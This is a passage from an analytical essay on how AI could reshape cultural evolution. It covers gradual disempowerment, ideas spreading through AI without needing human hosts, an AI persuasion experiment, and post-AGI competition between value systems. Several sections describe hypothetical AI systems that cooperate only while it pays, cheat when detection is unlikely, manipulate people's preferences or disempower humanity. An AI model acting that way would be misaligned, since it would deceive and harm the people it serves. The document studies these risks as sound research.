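People who pretend to accept a norm may come to believe in it. In the study of student drinking, male students' attitudes moved over time towards what they had wrongly believed was the norm. Centola and colleagues added this possibility to one version of their model. People who came to believe in the norm had nothing left to hide, so they stopped enforcing it. Pressure on the remaining opponents fell, and two-thirds of the population ended up refusing to comply. This result depends on the converts having only weak convictions. Converts in real life can be enthusiastic, and then the norm could last because people like it.

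If the office workers now sincerely enjoy answering messages at night, it isn't obvious whether anything is wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) defines the alignment of a society's institutions as the degree to which they satisfy what people want, and this definition is not meant to judge whether the institutions are ethical or just. Alignment in this sense can improve because people get more of what they want, or because they come to want what they already get. Measuring only satisfaction would not show which had happened.

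Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that people can notice when they have lost their jobs or their votes no longer matter, but may never feel that they have lost anything when their culture changes, because culture shapes the preferences by which they judge it. He calls this the "reflexivity problem". The problem is real, but he overstates the contrast. People can also get used to poverty or to having no vote, and some people in every generation complain about changes in music, manners and family life. Cultures also contain groups that disagree, so few people judge their culture entirely by one set of values.

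Sahoo's definition of "memetic capture" raises another difficulty because it requires that people can no longer recognise what has happened to them. Neither their approval nor their denial can then be evidence against capture. Any claim that a particular population has been captured therefore needs other evidence, such as how its preferences formed or how people behave when they have real alternatives.

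The philosopher Jon Elster proposed judging such preferences by their history as well as their strength. He used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour, and called preferences of this kind *adaptive*. The fox stops wanting the grapes because he can't have them, and he doesn't notice that this is the reason. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from changing one's mind after trying the alternatives.

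If the office workers had never been free to ignore messages at night, their liking for the custom might be adaptive. To test this, their employer could remove the penalty for several months. If most of them stopped answering and were glad to, their earlier approval would look like sour grapes. That explanation would be much weaker if they had tried both ways of working without pressure and still preferred to answer.

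But adaptation does not always mean that something is wrong. A person who loses the ability to walk may come to value a different kind of life, and an outsider who dismissed that judgement as adaptive would be arrogant and possibly mistaken. The standard can also miss influence that does not take options away. Someone may come to prefer an AI companion after thousands of flattering conversations, even though plenty of human friends were available throughout.

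*Reflective endorsement* deals better with that case. The test is whether people would still approve of a preference if they understood the alternatives and knew how they had come to hold it. The person with the AI companion might feel differently after learning that a company had trained it to keep users talking. But if they still valued the relationship, the company's motives would not be enough reason to overrule them.

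The main weakness of reflective endorsement is that nobody can observe what people would think under ideal conditions. Someone has to decide which information they need and when they have thought long enough. Reflection also relies on values people learned from their culture, so a thoughtful person can end up using those values to defend it. If they ask a chatbot for help, it may also influence their conclusion, particularly if its developers trained it to please users.

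The standards can therefore disagree. A woman who grew up in a strict religious community, with no realistic way to leave, might learn about other ways of life and how her upbringing shaped her, and still affirm her faith. Elster's standard gives us reason to be suspicious of how her preference began, but she endorses it on reflection. Someone else might choose an endless video feed over many other pastimes, without any pressure, and on reflection wish they didn't want it. In both cases, reflective endorsement seems closer to what we care about, because it leaves the final judgement to the person whose life it is. The history of a preference is still useful because researchers can investigate it and it can show what a person would need to reflect on.

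Another approach uses the preferences people had before AI changed them. Sahoo proposes that citizens' assemblies set the terms for new kinds of cultural AI before companies release them, so that people judge a system before it has influenced them. This avoids one source of bias, but an earlier culture shaped those people's preferences too. Many people once approved of customs that their descendants find appalling, and a rule that always favoured the older preferences would have protected those customs.

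People who have lived both ways can judge them better, though nostalgia or habit can still mislead them. The parents in the AI experiment went to school before chatbots existed, so they could compare their children's education with their own. Once nobody remembers school without AI, researchers will learn less from asking people whether they would prefer it. They would have to find schools that still teach without AI and ask students who have attended both kinds of school.

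## What changes if ideas no longer need people in order to spread?

Until recently, every custom needed people to carry it, so one that ruined all its followers would soon have died out. *Gradual Disempowerment* and Kulveit's essay *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* both argue that AI could weaken this limit, allowing a culture to become worse for people than any that has lasted so far.

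The paper's argument also covers economies and states. Economies have needed workers, states have needed taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures have needed people to create them and pass them on, so all three have had to keep people alive and reasonably content. AI could reduce the need for people by doing the same jobs. *Position*, the 2025 conference version, adds that trouble in one system can spread to the others, because wealth influences which stories people hear, and those stories influence how they vote and spend. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that humans could permanently lose influence, even if no AI system seizes power.

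AI systems can increasingly make, store and pass on ideas. An idea's survival will then depend less on whether the people who hold it do well, so worse ideas will be able to last. Sahoo calls the old dependence a "weak but real guardrail". He expects AI to replace people in making culture, choosing what others see, and helping people talk through their values. He thinks losing human conversation partners would matter most, because conversations between people keep culture tied to human experience.

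### The cattle-killing of 1856–57

In 1856 a young Xhosa woman called Nongqawuse, in what is now South Africa, reported a vision and prophesied that if the Xhosa killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise from the dead, bring better cattle and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already killing the herds, which Kulveit thinks made the prophecy easier to believe. By his figures, the Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and a year later about 40,000 people had starved to death. The survivors had to ask the colonisers for help. Kulveit knows of nobody who believes the prophecy today, and he concludes that it disappeared along with the community it destroyed.

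The disaster had other causes besides the prophecy. The Xhosa had lost land in a series of wars, disease would have killed many of the cattle anyway, and the colonial government used the famine to push survivors into working for settlers. Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Some Xhosa also rejected the prophecy and refused to kill their herds.

It is also unclear whether the belief disappeared because it killed the people who held it. Believers expected the dead to rise on a particular day, and when that day passed, the prophecy would have lost most of its credibility even if nobody had starved. In the United States, followers of the preacher William Miller expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Nearly all of them survived the disappointment, yet hardly anyone now believes that Christ returned that day. Kulveit calls our disbelief in the Xhosa prophecy "overdetermined",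 so his account is compatible with a failed prediction. But the failed prediction makes the case weak evidence that harmful ideas disappear because they kill the people who hold them.

Some deadly ideas also come back. Commenters on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* mention Shakahola in Kenya, where followers of a preacher starved themselves, and the "Werther effect", a rise in suicides after one is widely reported. Survivors, reporters and books can pass on an idea after the people who acted on it have died.

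### How deadliness limits spread

Kulveit bases his argument on the *virulence–transmission trade-off* in epidemiology. A pathogen that multiplies faster often makes its host both more infectious and more ill. This helps the pathogen spread up to a point, but a host who dies quickly has little time to infect anyone. Kulveit contrasts COVID-19, which killed only a minority of those it infected and spread around the world, with Ebola, which kills a large share of its hosts and spreads poorly. COVID-19 fits the trade-off only loosely, because people mostly pass it on in the first days of infection, well before anyone dies of it.

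A better example is the myxoma virus, which the Australian authorities released in 1950 to reduce the country's rabbit population. The original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, the most common strains killed more slowly and less often, though they still killed most of the rabbits they infected. Dependence on a host can therefore reduce harm, but a great deal of harm can remain.

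The same seems true of culture. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries. The practice crippled women, but they could still raise daughters and bind their feet. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, survived for more than two centuries by converting adults and taking in orphans. Kulveit notes that an ideology can also last by directing its harm at outsiders.

The guardrail may also have weakened before AI. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that cultures face much weaker selection than they did a few centuries ago, and that selection has much less variety among cultures to act on. He thinks norms are drifting away from what helps a society last, with falling birth rates as one apparent result. But having fewer children may be good for the people who choose it. Host dependence mainly protects what helps a culture survive, which can differ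 from what makes its members' lives go well.

### A worked example

A simple sum with invented numbers shows what could change. Let α be the harm that a variant does to the people who hold it. Suppose that more gripping variants are both more harmful and more infectious, so that a holder passes a variant on at a rate of √α. Holders forget it or lose interest at a rate of 1, and it kills or ruins them at a rate of α, so they hold it for an average time of 1/(1 + α). The amount of spread from each holder is the rate multiplied by the time:

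spread through people = √α/(1 + α)

Spread is highest at α = 1, where it equals 0.5. At α = 9, holders pass the variant on three times as fast as at α = 1 but for only a fifth as long, so spread falls to 0.3. One unit of spread could stand for ten copies or a thousand, because only comparisons between variants matter here.

Now suppose that AI systems add 9.5 units of spread to every variant, regardless of its effect on people. Finally, suppose that harmful variants also extract money or work from the people who hold them, and that these resources add a further 0.05α of spread through AI.

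| How variants spread | Mild variant (α = 1) | Harmful variant (α = 9) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through people only | 0.5 | 0.3 | −40% |
| Through people and AI | 10.0 | 9.8 | −2% |
| With resources drawn from people | 10.05 | 10.25 | +2% |

If the two variants start out equally common and only people carry them, the selection rule reduces the harmful one to less than 1% in nine rounds of copying. With AI carriers, this takes 228 rounds. Selection still works against the harmful variant, but so slowly that chance or a small advantage of another kind could outweigh it. With the resources included, the harmful variant grows from 1% to a majority in 234 rounds.

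Spread through AI makes harm to people almost irrelevant to a variant's success, but does not itself favor harmful variants. The harmful variant's advantage in the last row comes entirely from the resources, and it would still win by 0.75 to 0.55 without the 9.5 units. Its advantage disappears if each unit of harm provides resources for less than 0.025 units of spread.

Cigarettes show that a harmful habit can fund its own spread without AI. Smoking kills up to half of those who never quit, yet it became common around the world, partly because smokers' money paid for advertising. More addictive cigarettes brought in more money and did more damage. AI could make this easier, because money can buy computing power directly, whereas cigarette companies had to find people to write, print and display their advertisements. Kulveit thinks ideas that persuade people to put resources into spreading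 them through AI are a more likely danger than direct self-destruction.

The least realistic assumption is that resources keep rising in proportion to harm, since a ruined person has little left to give. Suppose instead that people's contributions stop rising once α reaches 4. The variant at α = 4 then scores 10.1, compared with 10.05 for the mild variant and 10.0 for the very harmful one, so selection favours a variant that takes a lot from people but leaves them able to earn.

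### Why independence alone does not favour harm

One of the essay's readers objected that, by the same reasoning, most of the world's ideas should have evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa, since those ideas have never needed Xhosa people in order to spread. Yet the Xhosa now number more than nine million. Another commenter replied that if ideas don't depend on a group, selection should neither favor nor penalize ideas that harm it.

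That reply is right, and Kulveit's own comparison with viruses that jump between species supports it, because a virus that doesn't need a particular host species to spread can be either deadly or harmless to that species. Rabies circulates in dogs and other animals and almost never passes between people, yet it kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms. Simian foamy virus also reaches people through animal bites and doesn't normally spread between them, but it causes no known disease.

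Indifference can still be dangerous when two groups want the same resources. British ideas about empire did not need Xhosa believers, because they spread among people who gained from Xhosa land and labour and suffered little of the harm. I think this part of the history fits the argument better than the prophecy does, because the ideas did not depend on the people they harmed. The Xhosa survived, but they could not make the colonisers' culture serve them. AI could put humanity in a similar position only if there were a comparable conflict, for instance over electricity or land, or if somebody profited from the harm.

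Useful practices can also decay without any selection for harm. Cave fish lost working eyes over many generations, partly because blindness was no longer a disadvantage in the dark. People have kept many cultural practices because they helped, such as rules for settling quarrels or looking after small children. If AI systems rewrite such practices many times, and their spread doesn't depend on whether they still work for people, random changes will damage them more often than improve them. People who still use a practice can notice and correct the damage, so the danger is greatest for practices that people have handed over completely to AI systems.

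### How far can ideas do without people today?

One commenter asked what it means for an idea to replicate "on AI substrate". Books have preserved ideas without living believers for thousands of years, and the Xhosa prophecy survives in libraries. But an AI agent can be a host in a way that a book can't, because it can rewrite an idea, choose who reads it and act on it.

Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, make a similar point about language models and outline a mathematical model in which variants spread and change among people and language models. Part of it describes how exposure to a variant builds up and fades:

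dE/dt = r·(N·x − E)

*E* is the accumulated exposure, *N* is how much text people and models produce, *x* is the variant's share of that text, and *r* is how fast old exposure fades. Solé and colleagues assume *r* is higher for people than for language models. Suppose *r* is 1 per year for people and 0.05 for models, and everyone stops mentioning an idea. After ten years, people have lost more than 99.99% of their exposure, while the models keep 61%. A model could therefore bring up an idea long after everyone who believed it had died.

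Solé and colleagues warn that ideas copied by machines are no longer closely tied to human interests. But their model can't show whether such ideas would harm people, because it has no term for harm and isn't fitted to data.

For now, people also build, power, repair and pay for the machines, so a variant that killed off humanity would soon lose its AI carriers as well. This is a good reply to the most extreme version of the argument, but a weaker one to milder versions, because dependence on people in general is a much weaker protection than dependence on the people who are harmed. An AI company needs enough customers, not any particular customer. If a chatbot persona ruined one user in 10,000, the company might not notice the lost subscriptions, and its other users would keep paying for the machines that run the persona.

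### Would people's money and instincts protect them?

People might still control culture by choosing what to consume. A commenter on *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* quotes Tom Davidson, who has written on gradual disempowerment. Davidson accepts that an anti-human ideology could flourish among AI producers, since its advocates would no longer lose out by dying. But he expects people to own enormous wealth and keep their strong survival instinct, so AI producers would have to cater to them. People would also avoid AI systems whose private culture made them treat people badly.

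In the same discussion, Kulveit objected that money doesn't protect anyone from ideas, because culture helps decide what people want to buy. If the Xhosa had voted, he wrote, "they would have voted to kill the cattle". The disagreement is therefore about how far AI can change what people want. One commenter thought the danger depends on "superpersuasion", an ability to change minds far beyond any human's. The reply called this misleading and gave the example of the philosopher William MacAskill. He has no superhuman powers, but he helped develop a set of ideas that led many people to give away money or change careers.

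*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how far AI can move people's opinions. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either a person or a language model, and nobody told them which. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved them.

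| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, voted on which proposals to argue for, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, none of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI average.

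The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. Models held to human length and speed did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing false information from a partner. Variants that come with many claims could therefore have an advantage whether or not the claims are true.

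In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence. The worked example depends on this kind of resource, though the amounts here were very small and most people would approve of the cause.

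The effects mostly faded. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among people from the policy experiments who responded, the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The researchers could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

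A small lasting effect matters more if people have such conversations often. If the effect fades at a steady rate, it loses about 17% a month. A person who had one such conversation every ten months would never move more than about 15 points. With one a month, the shift would build towards 74 points if each conversation had the same effect as the first. Later conversations would very likely have less effect, because people who already agree have less room to move and may stop listening. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

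These results strongly suggest that AI can influence people enough to matter, but they fall well short of superpersuasion. A lead of four or five points over a champion debater is substantial but not overwhelming, and paid participants gave the AI their attention for fifteen minutes. Opinions about policy are also easier to change than the wish to stay alive or have children. Because the researchers chose what the models argued for, the study shows what someone with a goal could do with AI, not that ideas would gain this power by themselves.

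### Ordinary waste or catastrophe?

A commenter in Belgium asked what would be left to fear if his country still had police, property rights and elections. He set aside violent takeover as a separate, already familiar danger. Kulveit replied that people might choose to give their resources to AI successors, or to enter machines that keep them happy, and then stop caring about the outside world. They might also accept more and more limits on their freedom in the name of safety, or make sacrifices for an ideology that claims to have solved morality.

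The commenter agreed that many people will use their resources badly, but saw this as a matter of degree. He imagined four people who each own distant stars. Amy leaves hers to a digital copy of herself, which alters itself until it wants things she would have hated. Bob fills his planets with happy, fairly ordinary human societies. Charles does the same but rearranges his stars to support a hundred times as many people, and Dorothy finds a still better use for hers. If Bob's result is worth 1, Amy's is worth 0 and Charles's is worth 100. Bob's failure to copy Charles therefore wastes 99 times as much as Amy's mistake.

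His numbers depend on the view that a hundred times as many happy people is a hundred times as good, which many philosophers reject. The comparison also leaves out whether people can correct their mistakes. Bob could still learn from Charles, but Amy has nobody left who wants what she wanted. When people make separate mistakes, others can see the results and choose differently, which they couldn't do if a culture pushed everyone towards the same irreversible choice. Poor choices seem to me like ordinary waste when they are varied and reversible, but much more like a catastrophe when they are neither.

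Another commenter thought that mild versions of the problem were likely but wouldn't threaten humanity's future. He guessed that the chance of a version that did was perhaps 10%, but that assumes people have trustworthy AI advisers.

### Speed and the two kinds of disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that AI could make culture change too fast for people to respond, which would be a problem even if ideas still needed people in order to spread. Sahoo explains the fear that AI systems will produce and test new variants faster than societies can develop "antibodies" against the harmful ones, such as habits of suspicion, laws or warnings to children.

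Suppose the variant in the earlier example, which starts at 1% with a 10% copying advantage, does harm that takes a year to show. If people copy once a month, only about 3% hold the variant when the harm appears, and everyone else can learn from them. If they copy daily, nearly everyone holds it after a little more than three months, before anyone has seen the harm. Lung cancer usually appears decades after a person starts smoking, which is one reason cigarettes spread so far before most people understood the danger.

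AI could also speed up the response, for example by searching medical records for early signs of harm. But some evidence will still take decades to arrive, such as evidence of how a childhood spent with AI companions affects people at 40.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people lose influence over culture as AI systems take a larger part in it, though people's lives may be as good as before or better. Chess is a small example. The strongest games are now between computer programs that no human player can compete with, but millions of people still enjoy playing one another. In absolute disempowerment, culture makes people worse off.

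In the worked example, people account for only 5% of the mild variant's spread once AI carries it too. They have lost most of their relative influence even if that variant wins. They are worse off in absolute terms only if the harmful variant wins, which required the extra resources. But with only 5% of the influence, people would find it harder to stop the harmful variant by refusing to pass it on. The relative loss therefore matters even while people are well off, because they may later need the influence they have lost.

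## Would long competition among AI systems leave values that people recognise?

A value such as kindness can spread or die out like any other cultural variant. If AI systems come to hold most resources and make most decisions, the values that guide them will compete too, and over centuries even a small disadvantage could eliminate a value that people care about. Researchers have held workshops on the world after AGI since July 2025. After the first, an organiser concluded in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible scenario that respects human interests.

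### Values that care only about growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith opened that workshop with a talk called "Can Goodness Compete?" He expects people to lose to AI at almost every kind of work, but thinks human values could still win. When parents hire a guard for their children, the guard does the work, but the parents' care directs it. AI systems could similarly do all the work in a world that human values direct. This might fail because engineers find it harder to point an AI at goodness than at something easy to count, such as clicks. Carlsmith asks what else could go wrong if they managed it.

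Competition could cause waste that every competitor dislikes, a problem often discussed under the name "Moloch". In a race to settle distant stars, each side might burn most of the resources it finds to arrive before its rivals. All would gain from a binding agreement to slow down, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that better technology will make such agreements easier. But no agreement will stop a competitor that likes the race for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such competitors "locusts", a label he came to regret, because they want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible.

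Agents with good values can compete with most rivals by copying their strategies. According to the *strategy-stealing assumption*, a term Carlsmith takes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, an agent that wants happy people and one that wants paper clips can gather resources in the same way, and differ only in what they finally do with them.

Suppose two civilisations start with equal wealth. One reinvests all its income and grows by 10% a year. The other spends a tenth of its income on leisure, art and care for the weak, and grows by 9%. After 100 years the second holds 29% of their combined wealth, and after 500 years about 1%. It could keep its half by reinvesting everything until its rival chooses to stop growing or both run out of room, and only then spending on these things. If neither ever happens, it can never start spending on them without losing share.

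Even so, after 100 years the second civilisation is more than 5,000 times as rich as at the start. Its falling share harms it only if the larger civilisation can take what it has, or if both need the same limited land or energy. Much therefore depends on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack, and nobody knows whether it does in conflicts between stars.

Carlsmith lists other possible handicaps. Good agents may refuse to lie or exploit others, stop to think while rivals act, or spend resources on protecting fragile human bodies. Rivals may also hold values that are easier to persuade others to accept. He admits that this test is demanding, because he can pick the most dangerous opponent from all possible value systems, even one that real competition might never produce.

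His main remedy is to stop people from creating locust-like agents, or to limit the growth and weapons of those that exist. This frightens him, because an authority strong enough to enforce it could become a tyranny or stop all further learning, but he thinks the best futures need a good deal of such restraint. He also doubts that a world of locusts would have no value at all. They would need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness may come with any mind that can model itself. He is less hopeful that they would be kind, since those who cooperate with the strong often treat the weak badly.

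The number of competitors may also matter. At the same workshop, Morgan MacInnes, drawing on work with Allan Dafoe, argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell replied that if there are only two states, an equilibrium exists in which both maintain their citizens' welfare. Competition alone therefore doesn't determine how states treat their citizens, though the existence of this equilibrium doesn't mean that states would reach it.

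### Why competition might produce friendship

In *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025), Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, starts from the fact that competition produced people and their values. Millidge points out that plankton species compete fiercely for the same sunlight, yet none has replaced the rest. One reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, in which a type's success depends on how common it is. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, so its advantage shrinks.

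Millidge thinks selection favoured many human values because groups that cooperate defeat individuals who fight one another. Affection holds a group together, anger makes people punish cheats, and curiosity leads them to learn. Cultures then turned these drives into ideas such as honour and justice, which language models learn from human writing. He is wary of removing competition because he expects values would then change at random, mostly towards things that neither help their holders nor please anyone.

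Game theory can show what this account needs. Let *g* be what an agent gains by cheating a partner once, *L* what it loses in each later dealing if the partner finds out, *q* the chance that the partner does, and δ the chance, after each dealing, that there will be another. The average number of later dealings is δ/(1 − δ), so honesty pays if

q·L·δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

If cheating gains 2 (*g*), a partner that notices can impose a loss of 2 in each later dealing (*L*), and the chance of another dealing is always 0.9 (δ), there will be nine later dealings on average. Honesty is then the better strategy if the partner has at least an 11% chance of noticing. At δ = 0.3, cheating is better even if the partner always notices. Cheating is also better at δ = 0.9 if the partner is too weak to impose a loss of more than 0.2 per dealing, because the expected loss is then at most 1.8, which is less than the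 gain of 2.

Millidge names several conditions under which competition rewards cooperation, and he expects AI to change most of them.

| Condition | Its effect among people | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable power | Several people can restrain a stronger one | One system could become stronger than all the others together |
| Gains from cooperation | Trade leaves both sides better off | Systems that each pursue a single fixed goal may have little to trade |
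| Repeated dealings and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Better memory and longer lives could make reputation matter more |
| Some risk of deception | Honesty and loyalty are useful safeguards | Systems that read one another's internal states may not need them |
| Limited computation | People follow general rules such as "don't steal" | Systems could calculate in each case whether to cheat |
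| Separate individuals | Each person has to win others' help | Systems could copy themselves or merge |

Some of these changes could make AI systems more cooperative than people. Millidge thinks empires stopped growing partly because generals and officials pursued their own interests. An AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general and stay in close contact with it. He imagines many minds joining to form "super-minds", which would attract members by offering values they could all accept. Parts of a super-mind might still reproduce for their own benefit, as cancer cells do in a body.

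One reader questioned whether minds need shared values to merge. A mind that wants staples and holds 1% of the bargaining power can merge with a mind that wants paper clips in return for 1% of the weight in their combined goals. The merged mind would cooperate perfectly with itself while caring only about staples and paper clips.

Millidge also has to explain why other species competed for just as long and ended up less friendly than humans. In the 2021 talk *Cultural Evolution and Human Cooperation*, Muthukrishna points out that it is unusual for people to live and work beside strangers. Chimpanzees in a room full of strangers would kill one another, and a few centuries ago people also treated a stranger as a possible threat. So competition can produce broad cooperation, but in humans this took a particular cultural history.

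*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* listed a May 2026 talk by Muthukrishna on "Cultural Evolution and Alignment". *AI isn't coming for your job, it's coming for your mind* (2026), an article from the investment firm Baillie Gifford, reports his view that AI is a new system of learning alongside cultural evolution and individual experience. In this view, AI searches the whole record of human culture for patterns that people would miss. If that is right, AI systems would inherit the results of our history without having lived through it, and could start out with fairly human values. Whether they kept those values would depend on what later selection favoured.

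Researchers can begin to test this with current systems. Vallinder's *Cultural Evolution and Cooperation in AI Agents* studies whether language model agents keep cooperating when they learn from one another and some behaviours spread at the expense of others. Such experiments could show which of Millidge's conditions matter most, but agents that learned from human text may cooperate for reasons that would no longer hold after centuries of further change.

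### Cooperating without caring

The most serious objection to Millidge is that a capable agent can cooperate without valuing cooperation. One commenter on *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, a copy of his talk, points out that an agent may help a friend without caring about the friend. It may work out each time that helping benefits it, or it may have worked this out long ago and now help from habit. Such habits can fade, as when a child learns to ask his parents for lifts, then stops when he grows up and asking is no longer useful. An AI could just as easily drop a habit of treating people well once it stopped being useful.

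Under the inequality above, an agent that calculates will cheat once *q*, *L* or δ falls far enough, and an agent with a habit of not cheating will do so once it notices the fall. A real friend has a further reason not to cheat, so a small fall in those numbers won't change how the friend acts.

Another commenter compared AI systems with corporations, which have identities, keep agreements and protect their reputations. These traits make corporations useful, but a world with only corporations would have nobody in it to benefit. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Kirthana Singh Khurana argued at the first workshop that corporations also need outside pressure to serve the public.

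Millidge, in what appears to be his reply, largely accepts the objection. He says that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that cooperation among AI systems might not include people or resemble what we think of as good. A commenter also asks whether competition produced kindness only between people of similar power, given how people have treated other animals. A cow can impose almost no loss on a farmer, so *L* in the model is close to zero.

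Millidge expects that AI systems will be able to inspect one another, which might partly answer the objection. A partner could see exactly when a calculating agent would cheat. It might then prefer an agent that never would, and selection would favour something close to sincere loyalty. But the partner might also be satisfied with a contract that the agent can't break. Even sincere loyalty would be of little use to people if it extended only to other AI systems.

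### Would every successful civilisation condemn theft?

Andrew Critch, whose agent-agnostic processes appeared earlier, was due to speak on "Schelling Goodness" at the May 2026 workshop. The essay *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* explains the idea, starting with two friends who must meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the most obvious place and time. Such choices are called "Schelling points", after Thomas Schelling, who studied them.

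The essay then describes a thought experiment in which members of every kind of successful civilisation try to give the same answer to a moral question without communicating. Asked whether stealing is good or bad, they would look for an answer that the others could easily find. Any lasting group needs fairly reliable expectations about who controls what, and it is hard to describe a group that could last while praising theft. This is easy to notice, so everyone would expect the others to notice it and would answer "bad". The argument also applies between civilisations, because a group of civilisations would need the same rule.

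The essay's claim is narrower than a prediction that everyone will be honest, because a civilisation could recognise this answer without approving of it, or approve of it and steal anyway. The obvious answer may also be wrong. Suppose 10% of respondents favour "good" for a simple reason, 20% favour "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% favour "good" for a reason too complicated for us to find. Counting only the simple reasons, we might guess "bad", although 80% favour "good".

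A reader of *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that its question about stealing combines two different acts, stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders. A warlike civilisation might confidently expect others to condemn the first and praise the second. In another comment, a reader doubted that more advanced agents would think much about stealing, since the idea may depend on features of present human life.

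The definition of stealing excludes predation and parasitism when they are stable and everyone expects them, so an AI civilisation that took a steady, predictable share from people each year might break no rule against theft. Even if the argument works, it may protect only those who can already make others respect their boundaries.

### When norms wander

Robin Hanson worries that competition between cultures has become too weak. His worry depends on distinguishing selection within a culture from selection between cultures. One person can try a new song or phone regardless of what the neighbours do, but a rule about marriage or what earns respect works only if most of the people around them share it. Hanson therefore thinks such norms improve mainly when whole cultures with better ones outgrow, conquer or attract others.

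Selection within groups and selection between groups can have opposite effects. Suppose two villages each have 100 people, and 80 people in one and 20 in the other help maintain their village's canals. The canals benefit everyone in the village, so each person leaves 1 + *p* followers, where *p* is the share of the village that helps. Helpers leave 0.1 fewer because of the work. Helping becomes slightly rarer in both villages, falling from 80% to 79.1% in one and from 20% to 18.6% in the other. But the village with more helpers grows faster, so helpers rise from 50% to 54.5% of the combined population.

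If a government made up the difference so that both villages grew equally, the share of helpers would fall to 48.9%. If people moved until both villages had 50 helpers, it would fall to 48.3%. The first case corresponds to the weaker selection that Hanson complains of, and the second to the reduced variety.

AI could reduce the variety further. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) warns that the narrower range of text from language models could stall cumulative cultural evolution. The safeguard in its title depends on differences between groups, so it weakens as groups become more alike. In the example, the villages would have to stay different for the canals to last.

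Hanson uses "drift" more broadly than this report has so far, to mean any movement of norms that selection fails to correct, whether or not chance caused it. His main example is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and nearly halt innovation after only a little more than half a century's worth of progress at past rates.

Fertility has fallen across much of the world, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. If fertility in each of 20 cultures were independently as likely to rise as to fall, it would fall in all 20 about once in a million times. The more likely causes are shared, such as lower child mortality, longer schooling, contraception, the cost of housing, and imitation of other countries. Imitation would support Hanson's point about lost variety, but the other causes would reduce births even in cultures that had kept all their old norms.

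A norm of small families is also not clearly a failure in cultural terms. People can adopt it from teachers, films and friends, so it can spread widely even if its holders have few children. Selection between cultures also continues, as some religious communities still have large families and keep most of their children in the faith. If such a group made up 0.1% of a population and its ratio to everyone else doubled every 30 years, it would become the majority after 300 years. That is too slow to prevent the decline Hanson predicts, but it suggests that the decline might eventually reverse.

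Falling fertility therefore fits Hanson's theory but gives little reason to prefer it to others. Better evidence would be several norms that once helped societies last and are now weakening in ways that wealth and contraception can't explain. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson tries a broader test by asking three language models to list 100 Western cultural changes in each of four periods between 1400 and 2026, and to score whether each was a move towards a forager style of life. The same models chose and scored the changes, and they may have picked up similar theories of history from their training text, so agreement between them would be weak evidence. Hanson also counts the wish to restrain competition in order to protect shared values as a typical forager attitude, which is in effect a criticism of remedies like Carlsmith's.

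*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* applies the theory to AI systems and to detailed copies of human brains. People could copy such minds faster than the economy grows, so the minds' wages might fall to the minimum needed to run them. Cultures that managed badly could then collapse, so selection would be strong again. Hanson is less sure how varied digital cultures would be, because cheaper communication would make them more alike, while different groups might handle the change from human to digital workers in different ways. He sees no reason for digital minds to drift more or less than people do.

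Fear of AI might lead people to control digital minds so tightly that they could not form cultures of their own. Hanson thinks drift would then continue, and he considers this a drawback of AI safety work. He would let digital minds change their values about as much as people would have done without them. But strong selection would preserve whatever keeps digital minds running, which may have little to do with people. Carlsmith also fears life on minimum wages, because it leaves nothing for leisure or care. A commenter questioned part of this account, asking why minds in a virtual world couldn't easily prevent disease.

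### Could values be frozen?

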